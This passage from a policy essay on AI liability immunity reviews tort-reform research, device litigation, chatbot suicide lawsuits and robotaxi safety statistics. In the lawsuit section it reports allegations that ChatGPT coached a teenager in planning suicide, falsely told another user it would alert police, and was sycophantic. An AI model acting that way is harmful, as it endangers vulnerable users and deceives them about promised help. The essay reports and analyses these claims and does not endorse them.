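One of those reforms had the opposite effect. Under the traditional rule, a patient could collect all the damages from any defendant, even one who was only slightly to blame. Some states let patients do this only to defendants responsible for at least half of the harm. Cesareans then fell by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. Currie and MacLeod attribute the declines to doctors paying more for their own mistakes and less for other people's. If they are right, a law can improve safety by changing who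 pays, without giving anyone immunity.

According to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, a later study of births by Frakes and Gruber found that immune military doctors performed about 4% more cesareans. Fear of lawsuits could explain both this result and the earlier findings on military patients. It seems to make doctors test more, because a missed diagnosis can lead to a suit, and operate less, because surgery can go wrong. An AI company might react similarly, by testing its chatbot more thoroughly and having it say less to a suicidal user.

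The births are probably the closer parallel to AI. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits did more of what paid them best. If a chatbot company earns more when conversations last longer, immunity would remove one reason to end a conversation that is harming the user.

### Did limits on lawsuits reduce accidental deaths?

Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) has the most striking result in favor of limiting lawsuits. It compared deaths from accidents other than car crashes in states that did and did not limit lawsuits between 1981 and 2000. It linked the reforms to about 24,000 fewer deaths in total. Limits on product liability were associated with 3.8% fewer deaths a year, and caps on damages for pain and suffering with 3.5% fewer.

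Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability makes medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper and easier to get. One study they cite linked limits on damages to faster growth in the number of emergency doctors. People may also take more care of themselves when they expect less compensation. But Rubin and Shepherd could not tell which of these explanations was right.

The estimates are also fragile. Accidental deaths may already have been falling faster in the states that passed reforms. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state, the effect of limiting product liability fell to almost exactly zero, and the effect of the caps shrank to about 2%.

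The link with more deaths was more robust for one reform, which let courts in some states subtract what a victim's own insurance had paid from the damages. It was associated with 4.7% more deaths in the main analysis and about 3.6% more after allowing for state trends. Rubin and Shepherd point out that some defendants may pay nothing under this reform, which makes it the closest to immunity of the reforms they studied.

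*Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006), an earlier study, linked the reforms of the same period to about 7,500 more road deaths. Those deaths would also count against the 24,000, cancelling almost a third of it.

Even if the 24,000 figure were right, it would be little evidence of how much care manufacturers take. A company that sells ladders nationwide won't redesign them because Ohio caps damages, so comparing Ohio with its neighbors cannot show how the company would respond to a national shield. Helland and Tabarrok's study of small aircraft has a similar limit, since it shows how owners responded, not manufacturers. Rubin and Shepherd's result is better evidence for the second premise of the net-lives-saved argument, that lawsuits keep useful products and services from people who need them.

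### Makers of medical devices

Studies of medical devices are more relevant to an AI developer's decisions because they examine what companies invent and sell. Lawsuits can affect those choices as well as how carefully a company makes each product.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model in which a firm decides how hard to work on a new product. Its effort depends on the extra profit it expects plus

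(r<sub>O</sub> − r<sub>N</sub>)·H

where r<sub>O</sub> and r<sub>N</sub> are the chances that the old and new products injure someone, and H is what an injury costs the firm. Higher liability therefore encourages firms to replace a product with a safer one and discourages them from replacing it with a riskier one.

The formula compares the new product with the firm's own old one. Suppose a carmaker's driver-assistance system injures 20 people a year, and a new system would injure 10. If each injury costs the carmaker $1 million in liability, switching saves it $10 million a year. A start-up selling the same new system would get no such saving. It would have to pay $10 million a year in liability, which discourages it from entering the market even if its cars would replace human drivers who injure 100 people a year. The case for some relief from liability is therefore stronger for a newcomer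 than for a company improving a product it already sells.

Doctors' fear of lawsuits can also create demand for safer equipment. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), Galasso and Luo studied patents from 1985 to 2005 and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments. The drop was largest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopedics, and negligible in dentistry. The most heavily cited patents did not decline, so the lost inventions may not have been the most valuable ones. A similar effect is plausible in AI, because a hospital that could not be sued over a wrong diagnosis would have less reason to pay for a more reliable model.

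Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had both good and bad effects. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of the firms faced 37 mass litigations in total, which Galasso and Luo say covered more than 215,000 individual cases. During litigation over a type of device, which usually lasted about seven years, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The drop among competitors was about half as large.

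The number of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the slowdown did not spread to other types of device. Companies did not patent less, and they shifted some of their research toward safety. Devices they introduced during and after the litigation had fewer reports of harm, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. This suggests that the lawsuits made devices safer, but Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so there may have been fewer reports because fewer patients received the devices.

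The slowdown could cause deaths if it delayed safer devices. Lawyers advise companies to be cautious about redesigning a product during litigation, because plaintiffs may present the change as proof that the old design was defective. Seven years is a long delay for AI companies, which often replace their models within months. A rule that kept such changes out of evidence, or a deadline for resolving mass litigation, would address this problem more directly than immunity.

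The strongest evidence that liability can block useful products is the case of DuPont, a chemical company that supplied a small amount of material for jaw implants made by Vitek in the 1980s. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont because it could afford to pay. DuPont eventually won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, when DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants.

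Other large suppliers saw what had happened and stopped selling materials to implant makers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for implants then fell by 36% relative to those for other medical devices. That figure excludes jaw and breast implants, the products in the lawsuits, so the drop was in implants such as heart valves and artificial joints. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four or five years later.

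Galasso and Luo suggest the same thing could happen in AI. A large developer might sell a small medical start-up access to its model for a few thousand dollars a year. If the start-up's product injured hundreds of patients and the start-up went bankrupt, the patients would sue the developer. To avoid that risk, the developer might prefer to stop selling to medical companies.

This is a good reason to protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' mistakes, but not over its own. The 1998 law left implant makers liable, and DuPont had sold a standard material whose medical uses it did not control. An AI developer, by contrast, trains and tests its model, decides how it should respond to patients, and can change it after the sale.

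The medical studies disagree partly because the defendants had different amounts of control over the injuries. Liability seems to have improved safety where doctors and device makers could prevent the harm. It did the most damage where DuPont had to defend itself over another company's product. Doctors also took more care once they had to pay less for other people's errors. The amount of liability also matters. Galasso and Luo describe a study in which Viscusi and Moore found that large manufacturers' research spending rose with the cost of liability insurance until that cost became very high.

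### Where lawsuits put little pressure on AI developers

Immunity can weaken the incentive to be careful only where lawsuits supply one. For some harms from AI, λ is already close to zero.

One reason is that victims may be unable to prove what caused their injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Even if she does, the criminal, the developer and a company that modified the model may all have contributed to the theft.

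A claim can also fail because a family can't prove that the company's carelessness caused their relative's death. In the example of the $20 million safeguard, suppose the safeguard would have saved four of the ten people who died, but nobody can tell which four. Each family can show only a 40% chance that it would have saved their relative, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. All ten families could lose, even though the company's carelessness killed four people.

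These problems are less serious when the product leaves a clear record. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining the car's software. A chatbot's conversations are also usually saved, although a jury must still decide whether they caused a death.

Another reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk each year of an AI disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would be well worth having if it halved the risk, because it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so under strict liability the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by just $250 million a year.

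Negligence law gives the company a somewhat stronger incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts would hold it liable for the whole disaster, skipping the safeguard costs it $500 million a year in expected damages, which is still far less than $2 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider such liability unfair or harmful to society.

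Lawsuits can also take years to reach a final judgment, and most settle before a court has said what reasonable care requires. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts that see AI as socially useful to make its victims prove negligence. Negligence is harder to prove while the industry has few settled safety practices. But Calo also thinks negligence law can push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

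Immunity would therefore harm safety most where lawsuits work best, in cases like a driverless taxi hitting Joan Pike. It would have less effect on precautions against a disaster that could bankrupt the developer. The weakness of lawsuits in such cases is a reason for regulation, which can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt, rather than for immunity, which would deprive the victims of whatever the developer could have paid. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one, but they want both. Courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, so the prospect of damages gives companies another reason to obey the rules.

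### Would reputation, regulators and insurers be enough?

Doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits even though insurance pays almost all of the damages and their premiums depend on specialty and location, not their own record. Currie and MacLeod think doctors care because a lawsuit takes time, causes stress and can harm their reputation. A national database records every malpractice payment, and hospitals can search it before hiring a doctor.

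AI companies also have reputations to protect. In the safeguard example, the company will act only if each death would cost it at least $5 million. A widely reported death would cost it that much in a year if it drove away 50,000 subscribers who each bring in $100 of annual profit. Reputation is a weaker incentive when the victims are not customers. Passengers may keep using a taxi service that is safe for them and dangerous for cyclists. The incentive is also weak if the public can't tell which company was careless, because careful companies then lose customers too.

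Immunity would make it harder to get information about AI companies' incidents and test results. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, while journalists usually cannot. A legislature that relied on reputation instead of lawsuits would need to require companies to publish this information.

Insurers can push companies to be careful by charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. But a liability insurer pays only when its customer owes damages. If Congress made AI developers immune, their insurers would have nothing to pay and no reason to inspect their safety practices. Reputation and regulation could still push developers to be careful, but most of the pressure from insurers would disappear.

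American immunity would not protect developers from lawsuits in other countries. Axios reports that a European Union directive taking effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. A developer that sells the same model in Ohio and Germany would therefore still have a reason to fix it. The directive would not give developers that reason to fix products used only in America, such as driverless taxis that operate only in American cities or a version of a chatbot with weaker safeguards for American users.

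### What chatbot companies changed after the lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products after families sued over suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the company announced that it would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. A year later it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then a judge had let most of Garcia's case go ahead.

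In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning and taking his own life (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*). OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If both accounts are accurate, referring a user to a crisis line is not enough when the chatbot also helps the user plan suicide.

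Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of these seven people had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to agree with users. They are therefore challenging both the model's safeguards and the decision to release it. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing them.

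OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued and almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. Parents can receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact whom it could notify if the user might need support. It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

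The timing suggests that the lawsuits sped up these changes, but not by how much. The suits drew heavy news coverage, and politicians were also paying attention. Senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots, the day before Character.AI announced its own restriction. Immunity would not have prevented pressure from the press or from politicians.

In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and other harm. Damages of $10 million in each would total $120 million, or about 13 cents for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. That was probably not OpenAI's biggest worry, and it may have worried more about thousands of further suits, punitive damages and the release of embarrassing internal documents. Immunity would have removed all these risks.

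Miers and Yeh predicted that companies facing liability would have their chatbots recite crisis-line numbers and end difficult conversations, and would invest less in detecting suicide risk. Character.AI's first change resembles the crisis-line prediction, and its restriction on minors goes further than ending a conversation. Some teenagers lost a source of comfort, while others may have escaped an attachment like the one Garcia's son formed. Some will have moved to other chatbots, which may be more or less dangerous.

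OpenAI's changes fit the prediction less well. The company says it is investing more in detecting distress, and notifying a relative does more than giving the user a telephone number. It also kept changing ChatGPT during the litigation, even though plaintiffs might use the changes against it.

One of the suits shows why notification might help. Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by his mother's lawyers, ChatGPT had told him that it would escalate imminent suicide plans so that police could intervene. The lawyers say that he spent hours describing his plans on the day he died, and that nobody came because no such system existed. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if they are true, a working alert to someone he trusted could have saved him.

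Alerts could also do harm. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT may notify a parent might stop confiding in it, especially if the parent is part of the problem. False alarms could make adults stop confiding in it too. OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls, but gives no figures on whether fewer users came to harm. Without such figures, we cannot tell whether the changes have saved lives or mainly protect the company in court.

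## Can it be shown that an AI system saves more lives than it costs?

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has good evidence that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but it cannot yet show the same for deaths. Tesla's published evidence is much weaker. Nobody has a credible count of the lives that chatbots save or the deaths they cause.

### What a credible count needs

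A count of lives saved compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so whoever makes the count has to state the alternative. A driverless taxi might replace an average driver, a sober professional, a new car with automatic braking or a bus, and the choice of alternative can reverse the answer. In July 2026 New York's press covered a report that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hail drivers. Andrew Miller (2026) writes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that a third of the statistical case came from one crash in San Francisco. A human driving a Tesla at 98 mph had hit a line of cars waiting at a red light, killing someone in a car that then bumped an empty Waymo.

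The comparison also needs similar roads, weather and amounts of travel on both sides. Suppose a taxi fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but drives 180 miles for every 100 miles of human driving it replaces, because it travels empty between passengers and attracts extra trips. Injury crashes then fall by only about 68%. If the passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, the fleet might prevent hardly any injury crashes.

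A credible count must include both the deaths an AI system causes and the deaths it prevents, but crash rates show only the difference between the two. A fleet of self-driving cars that prevents 1,000 deaths and causes 100 has the same net record as one that prevents 901 and causes one. Telling them apart requires investigating individual crashes, as federal investigators did for airbags.

Investigators will face hard cases. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's published comparison would leave out this crash because it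 covers only surface streets. The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, although police records have the same gap for human drivers.

Finally, outsiders must be able to repeat the count. For cars, they need a list of crashes and the number of miles driven, and only the company knows the miles.

### How many miles are enough?

Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 they had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, used that rate to calculate how far a driverless fleet must go to prove itself. If F is the human death rate per mile, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a chance of (1 − F)<sup>n</sup> of driving n miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% when

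n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a death.

Each death in the record raises the requirement. The same method gives these figures:

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed to show it does no worse |
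|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

Measuring how much safer a fleet is takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a fleet's death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which summarizes RAND's results. A company can therefore prove fairly quickly that its cars are safer if they hardly ever kill anyone, but may never be able to prove it if they are only slightly safer.

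### Waymo's record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. It compares their crashes with police records of crashes involving human drivers. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

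Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and put the results on its website. They work out to the following numbers of crashes:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

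The figures for human drivers are estimates for the same cities, weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. They do not account for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo did not adjust the human figure for serious injuries in this way.

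Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a group funded by car insurers, reached a similar result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars from several companies. They excluded the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

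Some of that advantage arises because the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 reportable crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues treat this as a statistical bias, though it may also be a real benefit to the public. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because Waymos also had fewer crashes of every severity.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The average is the right comparison if driverless taxis replace drivers of every kind, but a poor one if they mostly replace sober taxi drivers. Insurance data allow a stricter comparison, with people driving the newest cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those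 drivers and 92% fewer than human drivers in general, so better cars explain little of Waymo's lead.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued in January that the question was still open. The evidence now seems strong enough to answer it for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, but the question is still open for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of self-driving cars, expects that a judgment will take a billion miles of driving, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

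Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and the San Francisco crash killed someone. Their national rate is also a poor match for Waymo because it includes freeways. In the IIHS data, which exclude freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

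At most three of the crashes in Waymo's count can have been fatal. If no more than one was, the record would show with 95% confidence that Waymos do better than human drivers, but with two or three it would not. The answer may therefore depend on a single crash like the one at the red light. Counting that crash is fair, because police records also include human drivers who were hit while standing still, but it is little evidence that the Waymo was dangerous.

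Simulation can add some evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating crashes that human drivers had can't reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

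Waymo's results also don't carry over to other companies. Cruise, a rival, shut down its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### Tesla's comparison

Tesla compares the distance its customers drive between crashes with a national average. Its *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) reports one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot on in the last quarter of 2022, and one for every 1.40 million miles when drivers weren't using it. It gives the national average as one for every 652,000 miles. On those figures, a car on Autopilot goes more than seven times as far between crashes as an average car.

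Electrek identifies four mismatches in comparisons of this kind, two of which concern the cars and their drivers. Teslas are newer than the average car, and their owners tend to be older and wealthier than the average driver, so they would probably crash less often anyway. Tesla's own figures support this. Even without Autopilot, its customers drove more than twice as far between crashes as the average driver.

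The difference in road types could explain much of the remaining gap. People mostly use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose a Tesla crashes once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles on city streets, with or without Autopilot. If 95% of Autopilot miles are on highways, but only 20% of other miles are, Tesla would record one crash per 4.2 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.2 million without it. Autopilot would seem to make driving 3.5 times safer even though it had no effect. Tesla's two real figures also differ by a factor of 3.5.

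Finally, Tesla's figure and the national figure use different definitions of a crash. Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national figure includes any crash reported to the police. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, but only about one that sets off their own airbags. Mixing the two definitions could make a car look about four times safer than it is.

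Autopilot may well prevent crashes, as Tesla says, but these figures cannot separate its effect from the effects of the roads, the cars and the drivers. They also measure the system and an attentive driver working together, so they are weak evidence of how safely the same software would drive alone. Electrek reports that Tesla does not publish miles by road type or crashes by severity, which outsiders would need for a fair comparison. Supporting Musk's claim about preventing 90% of road deaths would also require data on deaths, not just on miles between crashes.

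### Chatbots

The best-known evidence that chatbots save lives is the Replika study that Omary and Huddleston cite, in which 30 of about 1,000 people surveyed credited the chatbot with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* adds the case of a woman who said ChatGPT "literally saved my life."

Such accounts are a good reason to study chatbots, but they cannot show how many lives chatbots save. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 30 would have found help elsewhere. It also could not include anyone who had died. Many more people have suicidal thoughts than die by suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes an estimate by Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide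 over the next couple of years. If all 30 Replika users were at high risk, about one of them would have died without the chatbot. The number could be higher if some were about to make an attempt.

Randomized trials provide the missing comparison group. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. They gave it to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the chatbot group. This is evidence of a benefit, but staff monitored the conversations, and general-purpose chatbots lack that supervision. The trial was also far too small and short to measure an effect on deaths.

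A trial that could measure a chatbot's effect on suicide deaths would have to be large. If 3.5% of high-risk people would otherwise die by suicide within two years, and a chatbot reduced that by a fifth, researchers would have to follow about 20,000 of them for two years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has enough users for such a study, and it would not have to deny anyone help, because it could randomly give some users a crisis-line number and others the option of having a trusted contact alerted. But OpenAI doesn't normally learn which of its users die, so it would need users' consent to match their accounts with death records.

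National suicide rates cannot settle the question either. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and the number can change by a thousand or more from year to year. If chatbots prevented 100 suicides and caused 10, the total would fall by less than 0.2%, and nobody could distinguish that drop from the effects of the economy, access to guns or better treatment. Researchers could learn more by comparing places where people took up chatbots at different times, but they would need usage data from the companies.

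Deaths caused by chatbots are just as hard to count. Some families never see the conversations, so lawsuits probably miss cases. Techdirt points out that the users in the current lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot. If chatbots attract people in crisis, many users will die by suicide even if chatbots help most of them. A fair comparison would have to match users with equally vulnerable people who don't use chatbots. The strongest predictor of suicide is a person's past behavior, especially earlier attempts, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to that history.

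The Cato Institute suggests that there are dozens of unseen good outcomes for every tragedy. That could be true, but the available evidence cannot confirm it. The evidence also cannot show that chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

### New versions and rare disasters

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a new version would need about 16 months to complete 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

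Counting serious injuries as well as deaths would make the test quicker. For every million miles they drive, human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. Waymo could show that a new version does no worse than human drivers by driving it about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take less than a month. This would be good evidence about deaths too, unless the new version made crashes rarer but deadlier.

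Even then, a good average can hide a new danger. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Daniel Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). A company that expands from city streets to freeways will meet hazards that hardly appear in its earlier record. The problem is worse for chatbots, because a developer may change overnight how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user. A survey of people who used Replika several years ago is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot released this month.

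Past counts of lives saved and lost are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose an AI model saves a net 900 lives a year, but has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss from an attack is 1,000 lives a year, so on average the model causes more deaths than it prevents. Yet there is about a 95% chance that five years will pass without an attack, and the developer could then accurately report 4,500 lives saved and no disaster.

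Having more users helps measure the risk of separate accidents, but not the risk of a disaster that hits all users at once. Each mile a self-driving taxi drives tests whether it will hit someone, so a large fleet produces evidence quickly. A cyberattack that took over the whole fleet would affect every car at once, so a year without one is a single observation, however many cars there are. Five years without such an attack could not rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk as high as 45%.

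Engineers can still study such risks by attacking their own systems and working out how each safeguard might fail. But the results depend heavily on judgment and cannot be added to a tally of lives as crashes can. A legislature that granted immunity based on lives already saved would therefore also shield the developer from lawsuits over a disaster whose risk was never counted, unless the law made an exception.

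### Who should certify the count?

Outsiders can currently check Waymo's figures mainly because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive, so Teoh and colleagues had to leave every other company out of their comparison of crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the companies that report crashes, but without mileage it can compare only their mix of crash types, which could be the same for Waymo and a company whose cars crashed ten times as often per mile.

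The crash reports are also repetitive and incomplete. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents. Companies had redacted part, and sometimes all, of nearly every written account. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale," but the institute wants better federal monitoring as fleets expand. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) adds that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

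Waymo's defenders answer that the company is already open enough for independent checking. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee said there was no obvious crash data that Waymo should have released but hadn't. He agreed that outsiders should ideally do some of the analysis, such as classifying human crashes in San Francisco. This is a fair defense of Waymo, but a law could not rely on every company being so open, especially when a favorable count would save a company billions of dollars in lawsuits.

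For cars, NHTSA is the natural agency to certify the result. It already collects crash reports and can investigate companies that file incomplete ones. Congress could require companies to report monthly mileage for each city, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, and let independent researchers repeat the agency's calculations. Chatbots have no comparable regulator. Whoever certified them would need access to private conversations and medical outcomes, and enough expertise to run a trial, so the job would be closer to the FDA's than to NHTSA's.

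Since the evidence on deaths is so uncertain, the burden of proof may decide the outcome. If the developer has to prove that its product saves lives on balance, Waymo might succeed within a few years, while Tesla and the chatbot companies would fail for now. If injured people have to prove the opposite, almost every developer would keep its immunity, because the evidence is too weak to prove that either. The burden should fall on the developer because, unlike an injured pedestrian, it has the data, decides what to publish and can pay for a trial.

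A passage quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, similarly argues that a drug company cannot avoid the rules for testing a cancer drug by claiming that patients would die of cancer anyway.

The best argument against a heavy burden of proof is that waiting for certainty leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND modeling study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But that argument concerns when to allow the cars on the road, not whether their developers need immunity. Waymo drove its 271 million miles without immunity, and it can drive the next billion without it while gathering the evidence.

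## If the developer does not pay, who does, and is that fair?

Someone has to bear the cost of the injuries an AI system causes, however many lives it saves. Immunity moves that cost from the developer to the victim, the victim's insurers and the taxpayer.

### Where the loss falls

If the company whose taxi hit Joan Pike is immune, it pays none of her $900,000 loss. Her health plan pays $190,000 in hospital bills, her employer gives her $20,000 in sick pay, and Pike bears the other $690,000.

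Pike's health insurer would normally seek repayment from her damages. Without damages, it has to recover the money through premiums, so other members of the plan pay for the consequences of a repair that the taxi company put off. If she had no insurance, she might owe the hospital money for years, or Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, might pay.

Other people already pay for much of the harm that cars do. According to NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, people not directly involved in crashes paid about three-quarters of that sum, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and traffic delays. Taxpayers paid $30 billion. Private insurers paid about 54% of the total and crash victims about 23%, according to the radio station KOZE's report on the same study. But the $340 billion leaves out pain and lost quality of life, which bring the total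 to nearly $1.4 trillion. Health insurance doesn't cover those losses, so victims bear them unless they receive damages.

A Cato Institute article argues that even today's negligence rules push too much of the cost of crashes onto medical and disability insurers and taxpayers. It proposes making carmakers pay because they are best able to reduce that cost. Immunity would instead shift more of it to parties such as Pike's health insurer, which can't rewrite the taxi's software.

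### Can a justified act still require payment?

Pike still has bills to pay, even if the taxi company's fleet saved the lives of 90 other people this year. Immunity makes her give up most of $900,000, while her neighbors get the same safer streets for almost nothing. Someone can object to this without wanting the taxis taken off the road.

The best-known case on paying for a justified act is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). A steamship finished unloading at a dock in Duluth as a storm's winds reached 50 miles an hour. The crew could not get a tug, so they kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope that broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock." It compared the owner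 to a starving man who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it once he can.

The ship's owner had to pay in *Vincent* because those in charge of the ship chose to use the dock to save it. The court said the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. Two judges dissented, calling even the actual damage an inevitable accident. Most robotaxi crashes are more like the disabled ship. *Vincent* fits better if a taxi swerves into a parked car to avoid a child. The swerve would be right, but the parked car's owner would still have a good claim to payment.

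*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) argues that people should be compensated when they are injured, even by accident, by a risk greater than and different in kind from any they impose in return. People living under a flight path cannot endanger the planes above them, so the owner of a plane that crashes into their homes should pay. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot hurt in a collision should have to show that the other pilot was negligent.

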